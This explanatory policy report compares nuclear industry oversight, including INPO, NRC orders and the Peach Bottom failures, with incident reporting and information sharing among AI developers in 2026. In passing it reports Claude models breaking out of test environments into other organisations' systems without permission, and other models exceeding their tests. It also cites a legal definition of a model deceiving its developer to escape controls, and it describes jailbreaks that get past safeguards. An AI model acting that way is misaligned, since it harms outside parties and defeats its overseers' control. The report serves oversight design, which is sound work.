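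Plants can now also compare their performance data with the rest of the industry's on an INPO website, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. Executives therefore don't have to wait for the annual meeting to learn that a plant is falling behind.

### Insurance, training and the regulator

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual insurer, covers damage to plants and the cost of long outages. Its staff can read plants' grades at INPO's offices, and it charges less for plants with good ones. Severe accidents are too rare to show which plants are the riskiest, so the grades help the insurer judge risk. A company that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. By 2011 no company had tried to leave. The oil spill commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly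 discuss withdrawing such a company's cover.

Operators also share liability to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, every licensee must contribute. In an essay on insurance for AI, Reddy argues that this gave each company a stake in the others' safety and helped lead to the creation of INPO. The timing suggests shared liability was a minor cause, because Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975 and the companies founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

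INPO also accredits the programmes that train operators and maintenance staff, and the NRC generally accepts accreditation as evidence that a programme meets federal rules. A company that lost it would have to satisfy the agency some other way. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Reliance on the industry has had critics inside the NRC. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from a 1987 remark by an NRC official who complained that the agency had given in to pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

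Finally, INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. It rarely needs to threaten its members, since they know that the NRC can shut their plants down.

### The warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, which had two working reactors. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Most of the dates below come from that letter.

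| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1985 | INPO tells the chief executive, James Everett, that standards and accountability are weak |
| January 1986 | INPO gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade |
| June to November 1986 | The NRC criticises the plant's management, and the agency's chairman and senior staff official raise their concerns with Everett |
| November 1986 | INPO raises the grade to 4 |
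| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| 28 August 1987 | INPO briefs a committee of the company's directors |
| 14 September 1987 | The NRC's commissioners reject the company's explanation |
| Autumn 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the board committee |
| Later in 1988 | The company's leaders lose their jobs |

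Before the January 1986 grade, INPO's team had listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how people did their work. Of 44 other plants evaluated since the previous visit, only three had received the lowest grade. When INPO presented its findings, the company's managers disputed the details and won on four or five points, which then took up much of the discussion. Pate wrote to Everett that the plant would look worse than most even if INPO dropped a fifth of the items. Everett replied that his staff had raised the disputed points to help INPO improve its inspections, and he promised not to rest until the plant was among the best.

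Peach Bottom treated one of INPO's event reports similarly. In December 1983 Pate had warned members that operators at several plants had moved control rods incorrectly, which can damage the fuel, and recommended that every shift discuss the events. INPO followed this with a SOER. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the SOER on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986 a crew there made an error with the control rods.

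An INPO reviewer investigated whether training was to blame and concluded that it was probably not a major factor. The plant's accredited programmes covered the right material, and all four operators involved had recently passed tests on it, although none had taken the accredited initial course. Accrediting the plant's training could not establish how a crew would behave on shift.

### Which pressure worked

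INPO understood the plant's weaknesses early but did not discover that operators were sleeping, and it had raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the crews and raise standards. They reported the sleeping to the company's managers and, when that had no effect, to the NRC. The company's own investigation later heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

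The grades had little effect. The oil spill commission was told that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for ten months with that grade. This only partly tests peer pressure, because it is unclear how much other chief executives knew about the plant's grade in 1986. After the shutdown, though, a panel mostly of managers from other companies twice told Philadelphia Electric's leaders that they were failing to accept responsibility, and the leaders still did not change course.

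Insurance did not work either. In 1984 NEIL had required the company, as a condition of cover, to let INPO send the insurer every evaluation. NEIL should therefore have known about the rating of 5, but nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that it forced a change.

The NRC also failed to persuade the company, even when the agency's chairman tried. Only the order stopped the plant, and it did not change how the company was run. In its recovery plan, the company put much of the blame on the operators and proposed follow-up psychological assessments for them. INPO told the directors that any improvements were unlikely to last, because head office had not changed its approach.

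The executives continued to resist. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that outside consultants had traced the problems to the plant, not head office. The next day the consultants' president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, and relented only after a long phone call from Pate.

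In the January letter, Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and told the directors that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. INPO also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, and the company sent one to the NRC on 29 January. In the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), dated 12 February, Everett was still chief executive and promised to carry out the plan. The company replaced its leaders later that year, and the oil spill commission credited INPO with helping to bring about the change.

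The plant changed mainly because of the NRC's order. INPO had told Everett much the same things three years earlier, when the company could ignore them without serious consequences. By 1988 the plant was earning nothing and could not restart without the NRC's approval, so the directors had a strong reason to listen. INPO told them that the executives were at fault, which the executives were unlikely to tell them. If INPO had sent the same message to the directors and the NRC in January 1986, the plant might have changed a year earlier.

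INPO's advice was not always sound. It urged the directors to cut back the extra inspectors and committees in the recovery plan, some of which the company had apparently added to satisfy the NRC. INPO thought they would weaken managers' authority, and it was probably right that crews resented being watched. But the General Electric engineers were the same kind of outsiders, and without them the sleeping might have continued.

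### Hostages of each other

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation" and describes its success as surprising. According to the library record, he conducted well over one hundred interviews. The title refers to the companies' shared fate. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company depends on the conduct of the others.

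This helps explain why companies lent INPO their best people and let it judge them. It probably helped that most American electricity companies then had local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by improving another company's plant.

Shared fate does not fully explain why operators follow INPO, because Philadelphia Electric shared it too and still ignored INPO for three years. Shared fate gives good companies a reason to press a bad one to improve, but the bad company may not believe that it is the danger. Rees also recognised that INPO drew much of its strength from the NRC's power in the background. Peach Bottom made that power more vivid, because any chief executive who received a harsh letter from INPO after 1988 knew how Philadelphia Electric's dispute with INPO had ended.

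INPO did win other arguments without an NRC order. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The companies may have agreed because they expected the NRC to act if they didn't, which makes these cases weaker evidence of INPO's independent influence.

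### Did INPO make plants safer?

The main statistical evidence is a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that modelled INPO's effect on the fleet. According to E&E News, the study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, even when the work was meant to improve safety. Members therefore have a financial reason to cooperate. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, said that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

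But reliability is only a partial measure of safety. Davis-Besse was producing power while acid ate through the lid of its reactor vessel.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other changes after 1979. Nearly every company joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own standards in the same years, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Federal statistics show that American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 78 percent in 1998 and 90 percent in 2002. By the last part of that rise, INPO was already two decades old. Many states were opening their electricity markets to competition and larger companies were buying up plants, which gave owners new reasons to keep their plants running.

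Supporters also point out that the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In 1985 an NRC commissioner, quoted by POGO, cited the agency's estimate of about a 50 percent chance of another severe accident within 20 years. If that estimate was right and the risk had stayed constant, the country would still have had about a one-in-four chance of reaching 2026 without such an accident.

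INPO's results in its first decade were mixed. The NRC listed five plants with a total of nine reactors, including Peach Bottom, that were shut and needed its approval to restart. The oil spill commission found that no site had received a 5, the worst grade, since the late 1980s. The worst plants may have improved, or INPO may have become more lenient. The rise in output suggests that much of the improvement was real, but outsiders cannot check the grades because the evaluations behind them are private.

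INPO probably made plants safer, because it found real weaknesses and companies worked to fix them before its teams returned. But nobody has shown convincingly how much of the industry's improvement it caused.

### The fight over INPO's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on events at plants under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption protects commercial information that is "confidential". The NRC refused the request, and the project sued.

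The group had also asked for NRC papers about INPO's role. Dircks released most of them that September but withheld 18 in whole or in part, relying on reasons for secrecy that INPO had given in a letter.

The lawsuit took eight years. Under a 1974 test, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had difficulty meeting the first condition because it admitted it could force its licensees to hand over the reports. In 1991 an appeals panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether they would speak less freely to INPO without confidentiality. This would have been direct evidence for INPO's main argument, but the full court set aside the panel's decision, reheard the case and decided it without the testimony.

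In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four against the group. The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies must give the government, but adopted a simpler one for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the supplier does not customarily release that kind of information to the public. Judge Buckley, for the majority, called it common sense that people whose confidences the government betrays will stop cooperating. INPO gave its reports to the NRC voluntarily and did not publish them, so they met the test.

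The group warned that agencies and companies could now conspire to keep information secret by making reporting voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned to require much more reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. Buckley replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that judges would no longer ask whether the custom was reasonable. The reports concerned possible hazards at nuclear plants, and the public could have used them to judge how well the NRC was responding. Ginsburg considered that kind of public oversight the purpose of the Act.

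The dissent is more persuasive on this point, because the majority treated the harm from disclosure as obvious even though the NRC could demand the reports and nobody had yet tested whether employees would become less candid. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993 (Department of Justice, *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand*, 1993).

In 2019 the Supreme Court went further and rejected the requirement to show competitive harm, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. A newspaper had asked the government how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined a partial dissent that would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

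INPO's reports were already protected, so the ruling changed little for them directly. Its main effect was to remove the stricter test for information that companies are forced to submit. After 1992 the group could still hope that the NRC would one day demand the reports, which would have made them subject to that test. Since 2019, even a demand from the NRC might not make them public.

### Candour and the public

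INPO argues that people speak more frankly in private, and the Peach Bottom papers suggest that its own observers did. In April 1986, the observers recorded that a technical adviser had kicked an operator behind the knee in the control room while supervisors watched. The company disputed INPO's findings even in private, and it would presumably have fought harder if each one had been going to the press.

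But secrecy also protected the executives. People living near Peach Bottom did not know in 1986 that the industry's own experts had put the plant in the lowest category. Pate asked the company to send the letter to the co-owners and every director, which suggests that INPO was not confident they had the full story. Wider disclosure would have made it harder for Everett to treat the warnings as a private disagreement about details.

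The papers are public because the company gave them to the NRC, which released them after a 1989 request, before the *Critical Mass* ruling. The NRC could now probably withhold a similar letter, and outsiders would have much less evidence about whether INPO's private warnings work.

The two sides are partly arguing about different information. The case for confidentiality is strongest for what plant employees tell INPO, and much weaker for a plant's overall grade or the number of recommendations it has failed to carry out. INPO could publish both without identifying anyone who spoke to it. Its best objection is that companies would then fight over every grade, because lawyers and investors would be watching. Publishing after a delay of a few years would reduce that problem and still let researchers check whether low grades predicted trouble.

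### Fewer inspections and reluctant newcomers

The public's inability to check INPO matters more in 2026 because the NRC is using the industry's record to justify reducing its own oversight. At a conference in March, the agency's senior staff official, Michael King, said the proposed changes to oversight were largely due to long-term improvement in the industry's performance. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work of the operating companies and INPO gave him confidence in them. The discussion appears in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). E&E News reported in April that the plans include fewer inspections at power plants.

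There is a reasonable case for some cuts. Nieh, who has worked at a nuclear utility and at WANO's Atlanta centre, recalled a plant preparing to spend nearly $1 million because inspectors had asked about something that was not a violation. The plant could have spent that money on better equipment. King said that INPO had sometimes noticed declining performance before the NRC did. Robert Willard, INPO's president, said INPO now monitors plants continuously and is much more open with the NRC than it was 13 years ago.

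But INPO noticed the decline at Peach Bottom and could not stop it. Good performance under both INPO and the NRC does not show how plants would perform if either reduced its oversight. Willard told the same audience that a strong, independent regulator benefits the industry.

A second difficulty is that new companies may not join INPO. Nine were taking part in a Department of Energy programme that aimed to have new reactors running by 4 July 2026, but in April only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join an INPO programme but did not commit to it, and the other four did not tell E&E News whether they would join. INPO's supplier programme had 11 members in all and confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

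Some of the hesitation is understandable, because INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and a company with only a design has no plant to grade. INPO has set up an advisory committee to help it adapt. Morris thought newcomers were also more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits.

The pressures that keep older companies following INPO are weaker for these firms. Their leaders are newcomers among the industry's chief executives, and they have no fleet to lose if an accident turns the public against nuclear power, though an accident at one of their reactors could still hurt the rest of the industry. Insurers may give them a stronger reason to follow INPO, since they use its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. That pressure will grow as the firms get closer to operating.

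Aalo's adviser, Jimmy Glotfelty, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC is citing INPO's work as a reason to reduce its oversight of existing plants. If the NRC took the same approach to new plants before their owners joined INPO, it would be relying on a private system that did not yet cover them.

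## What AI developers and governments can do with a finding today

The closest thing AI developers have to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry set up in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement that all six signed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. Most reactor start-ups have yet to join INPO, and the Forum has similar gaps in its membership. Its members do not include xAI, now part of SpaceX, or any Chinese developer.

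### A private channel among six companies

Members share three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards, for example with a prompt that tricks the model into answering a request it should refuse (a jailbreak). Threats are attempts to break into or tamper with a developer's models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. A threshold finding belongs in this third category.

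A member that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats;
- developing models more safely;
- planning for incidents;
- testing models;
- improving safeguards;
- safety research;
- writing internal safety policies;
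- monitoring for misuse;
- finding weaknesses in the company's own systems.

These limits make sharing less risky. A developer that tells its rivals about a dangerous capability may also reveal how strong its next model is, so it will be more willing to tell them if they have promised not to use the information commercially. The list also permits the most useful response to a threshold finding, which is to run the same test on one's own model, much as a plant would check its cabinets for the cracked relay.

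But members do not have to share findings or act on the warnings they receive. The Forum has not announced anything like INPO's mandatory recommendations or its visits to check that plants have followed them.

The Forum has also published little about results. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reported that members had successfully shared the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The May brief credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document includes a count of warnings or an example of one company changing something because of another's finding.

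None of the examples is a dangerous capability, perhaps because jailbreaks are easier to share. A jailbreak that works on one model is worth trying on others, and sharing it reveals little about how a company builds its models. If so, the channel probably works best for the information that companies have least reason to hide.

The Forum keeps its channel separate from the government's. It stated in slides for a workshop that month that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", and the brief warns against designing a sharing system that accidentally triggers a duty to report. It argues that companies will tell each other less if doing so exposes them to a regulator. INPO defends confidentiality on similar grounds but still makes sure that the NRC hears of rule-breaking. The Forum could make a similar arrangement for the most serious findings without losing its members' trust.

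The law may also discourage sharing. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. The *Critical Mass* ruling and the Supreme Court's 2019 decision largely settled that last question in the companies' favour. Antitrust is a more serious obstacle, because rivals take a much greater legal risk when they agree to hold back a product than when they exchange test results.

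### Reporting laws that mostly wait for harm

According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities at first. Rivals could read the announcement, but it did not oblige them to test their own models.

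California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all regulate frontier developers. The table covers three of these sets of rules.

| Rules | Who receives an incident report | Deadline | Where the report may go next | What the recipient can demand of other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | The governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government; anonymised yearly summaries | Nothing, on the strength of one company's report |
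| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No set route to other developers; the office publishes a yearly report | No set procedure for questioning them about another company's incident |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules | The European Commission can question, test and restrict the models of any provider the rules cover |

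Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and is broadly similar to the other state laws. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of each large developer. An auditor with several clients might notice the same weakness in two of them, but its job is to report on each client separately.

The state deadlines are shorter than the NRC's 60 days for a written report, but the rules differ more in what a company must report. California defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This excludes deception during a test designed to provoke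 it.

OpenAI's finding about Astra was not an incident, because the company found the danger by testing the model. California can still learn of such findings, because large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The nuclear rules are stricter here, because Part 21 covers defects that have not yet hurt anyone.

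The office also has no way to turn a report into a warning to other developers. It may pass the report to other parts of government, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised summaries once a year. Annual publication is slow compared with the pace of AI development, and the summaries will leave out identifying details, the equivalent of the model number in a nuclear report.

The European code of practice goes further. It requires a developer's incident report to include the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective action and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that follow the code also give the AI Office a risk report when they release each model, so a threshold finding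 should reach the office before anyone is hurt.

The European Commission also has something like the NRC's power under section 50.54(f). It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for information and fine it for a misleading answer. If it finds a serious risk across the EU, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Its power to fine these providers began only in August 2026. The AI Act has no procedure for putting the same questions to other companies after one reports a finding, but the Commission could probably write to each of them. It could not easily use these powers on a model that a company built and uses only in the United States.

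Some developers have made their own reporting commitments. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had committed to telling the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Each company also defines its own levels, so the two pledges use different scales. A yellow inspection finding from the NRC means the same thing at every plant, but a developer that reads about OpenAI's "critical" rating must first work out what would qualify its own model for that rating.

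### The federal promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but Nvidia and xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which are also Forum members, did not sign.

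Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

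| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a first review by the board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. All of this reporting also stays within one company, going up from engineers to auditors to directors. INPO made progress at Peach Bottom only when it went past the chief executive to the board, which shows why reporting to directors is useful. But the accord would not require an auditor who found a dangerous capability at one company to warn another.

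The accord provides for regular meetings on standards and best practice, and one of its terms suggests how a lesson might spread through them. The companies promised to make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Three of them had already disclosed related incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their tests.

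This looks like a generic problem in the NRC's sense, because companies with separate models but similar ways of testing them had similar failures. All six signatories have now accepted a general aim in response. An INPO report on the same events would have recommended specific changes to test environments.

### One developer's models in June 2026

The American government can act much more forcefully than the accord suggests. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the ban as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

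The government lifted the ban nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the ban was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Meserole's testimony to Congress, eight days before the letter, gives this some support. He said that an earlier version of Mythos had been the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of hacking skill, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had recently solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

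The ban named two products of one company, so it did not cover a rival's model that could do the same things. The NRC's seismic orders of March 1979 also named particular plants, but the agency chose all five because engineers had used the same faulty program for their pipes. Each order listed what the licensee had to do to restart, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the ban in June 2026.

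Export controls were also a poor fit, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and people of any nationality can misuse a dangerous model. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), a discussion by a former State Department legal adviser, treats this use of export controls as unprecedented. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) takes the episode as evidence that everyone involved needed a more stable system of regulation.

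Government officials then raised the concern with a second company. They asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI did so, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The request was private, so other developers had no notice describing the problem and no test to run, though they could guess from the news that officials were worried.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has a framework for reviewing models before release but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Senate committee complained in 1998 that companies felt obliged to follow the NRC's informal requests. That complaint would apply more strongly here, because the NRC at least published its requests and the rules for making them.

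### The weaknesses in encryption

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that they had promptly told the government and that the public was in no immediate danger (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

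Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was fairly safe, whereas the later findings concern encryption that people rely on now.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, privately told two federal bodies that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The two bodies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could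 with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did.

The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December and urged organisations to move to the newer standards. Google and other major technology companies backed the call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The companies and the government coordinated their statements of 5 December after several days of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

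This went better than the June case. The companies came forward although no law required them to. The government heard from more than one of them, so it could see that the problem was not limited to one model. It then warned the people at risk and told them what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

But the public warning was for organisations that use encryption, not for AI developers, whose models might soon be able to find the same weaknesses. Again, the concern passed between companies through a private government request. A developer that had not talked to the NSA could have learned of it only when the news came out, months after the first reports.

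Some secrecy was justified because a description of the weaknesses would help an attacker. But the NSA could have sent every frontier developer a confidential notice and later published only its title, date and type of recipient, as the NRC does with some security advisories.

The two sides disagree about how much a pause would help. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and stopping the research would leave less to steal. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to fix it. The evidence in this case supports their first argument. If two of the companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third developer elsewhere could probably do so too, and a pause by three American companies would delay that very little.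 A short pause might still have been worth requesting while the government prepared its warning.

The separate discoveries are also the best evidence so far that one developer's finding is a good reason to test other developers' models. This evidence is not conclusive, because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses or how similar their methods were.

### Where the finding stops

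The table sets the steps of the nuclear procedure beside their nearest AI equivalents in December 2026.

| Nuclear step | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Report an event | Incident reports to California and the EU, and to New York from January |
| Report a defect before it does harm | Risk summaries to California, model reports to the EU's AI Office, and voluntary disclosures |
| Judge whether it matters elsewhere | No published procedure in the United States; in the EU, a panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to a risky model |
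| Warn every company that may be affected | The Frontier Model Forum's channel, for its six members |
| Compel each company to answer | The European Commission's requests for information |
| Require a change | The Commission's powers over each provider; American export controls |
| Check the change and close the matter | None that covers several companies |

The United States most lacks a way to judge whether a finding matters elsewhere. According to an advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the country had no central database of AI incidents in December 2025, so companies could not learn from each other's incidents. The state laws have since created separate collections of reports in different offices, with no common procedure for comparing them. The NRC was in a similar position before Three Mile Island.

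Staff at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can compare what developers tell them, and the encryption case suggests they do. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. So officials may already be doing part of the missing step in secret. But companies cannot learn from judgements they never see, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

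Compelling developers to answer is also harder in the United States than Europeans might expect. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions in writing, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots. But its job is to protect consumers and competition, and these companies hold no licence that it could suspend if the answers were alarming. After OpenAI's Astra announcement, no American agency had a standing procedure for asking every other developer whether its models could do the same.

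The last step is almost entirely missing. When the NRC closed its bulletin on open phases, it could list which reactors had dealt with the fault and which had not. The government may know which companies complied with the request to pause work on encryption, but it has not told the public, and the companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

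## Designing an industry-wide notice for AI developers

An AI equivalent of the NRC's bulletin would let an agency ask every developer about a danger that one of them has found. Its designers would have to decide what developers must report, who judges whether the problem exists elsewhere, what document to send, how to get truthful answers, what recipients must do, how to check that they did it, and when any restriction ends. Most of these steps would need a new law.

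### What others have proposed

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the proposal closest to a bulletin. A developer would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then demand access to the model to find the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. In Ortega's example, an attacker uses a model to write convincing fake emails to staff at an electricity grid operator. The developer telephones the agency after six hours, and the agency warns the operator. Twenty days after the first report, the agency starts looking for the cause and finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the software that screens requests. It then requires other developers to test their models against similar jailbreaks.

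Ortega justifies that last step, a fleet-wide obligation, by pointing to the NRC's power to change its rules after an accident. But the NRC usually has to pass the backfit test before using that power. Ortega says only that changes should be proportionate and leaves the standard to later work. Companies would probably fight hardest over that standard, as licensees did.

In their Oxford study, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) put more weight on industry, making five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that voluntary schemes can use companies' expertise to reduce risk without overburdening them. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that such schemes also need backing from a regulator.

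*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The report is about protecting models from theft and misuse, but someone drafting a notice also has to choose who will enforce it.

| Approach | Coverage | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
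|---|---|---|---|
| Law with government inspections | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Condition of federal contracts | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one approach for all circumstances, but they think strict government-led standards may be justified if officials believe that AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. Regardless of that risk, a notice needs a law behind it because it has to apply even to the company that least wants to answer.

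### What developers must report

Developers should have to report a threshold finding when they make it. Most AI reporting rules apply only after harm occurs, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did little harm, so a rule that depended on harm would not have required a report.

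Ortega proposes defining in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. Staff on duty could check an event against the document instead of guessing whether it might lead to a disaster. As Ortega acknowledges, a developer could avoid reports by claiming as little as possible, so the agency might need to review each case before release.

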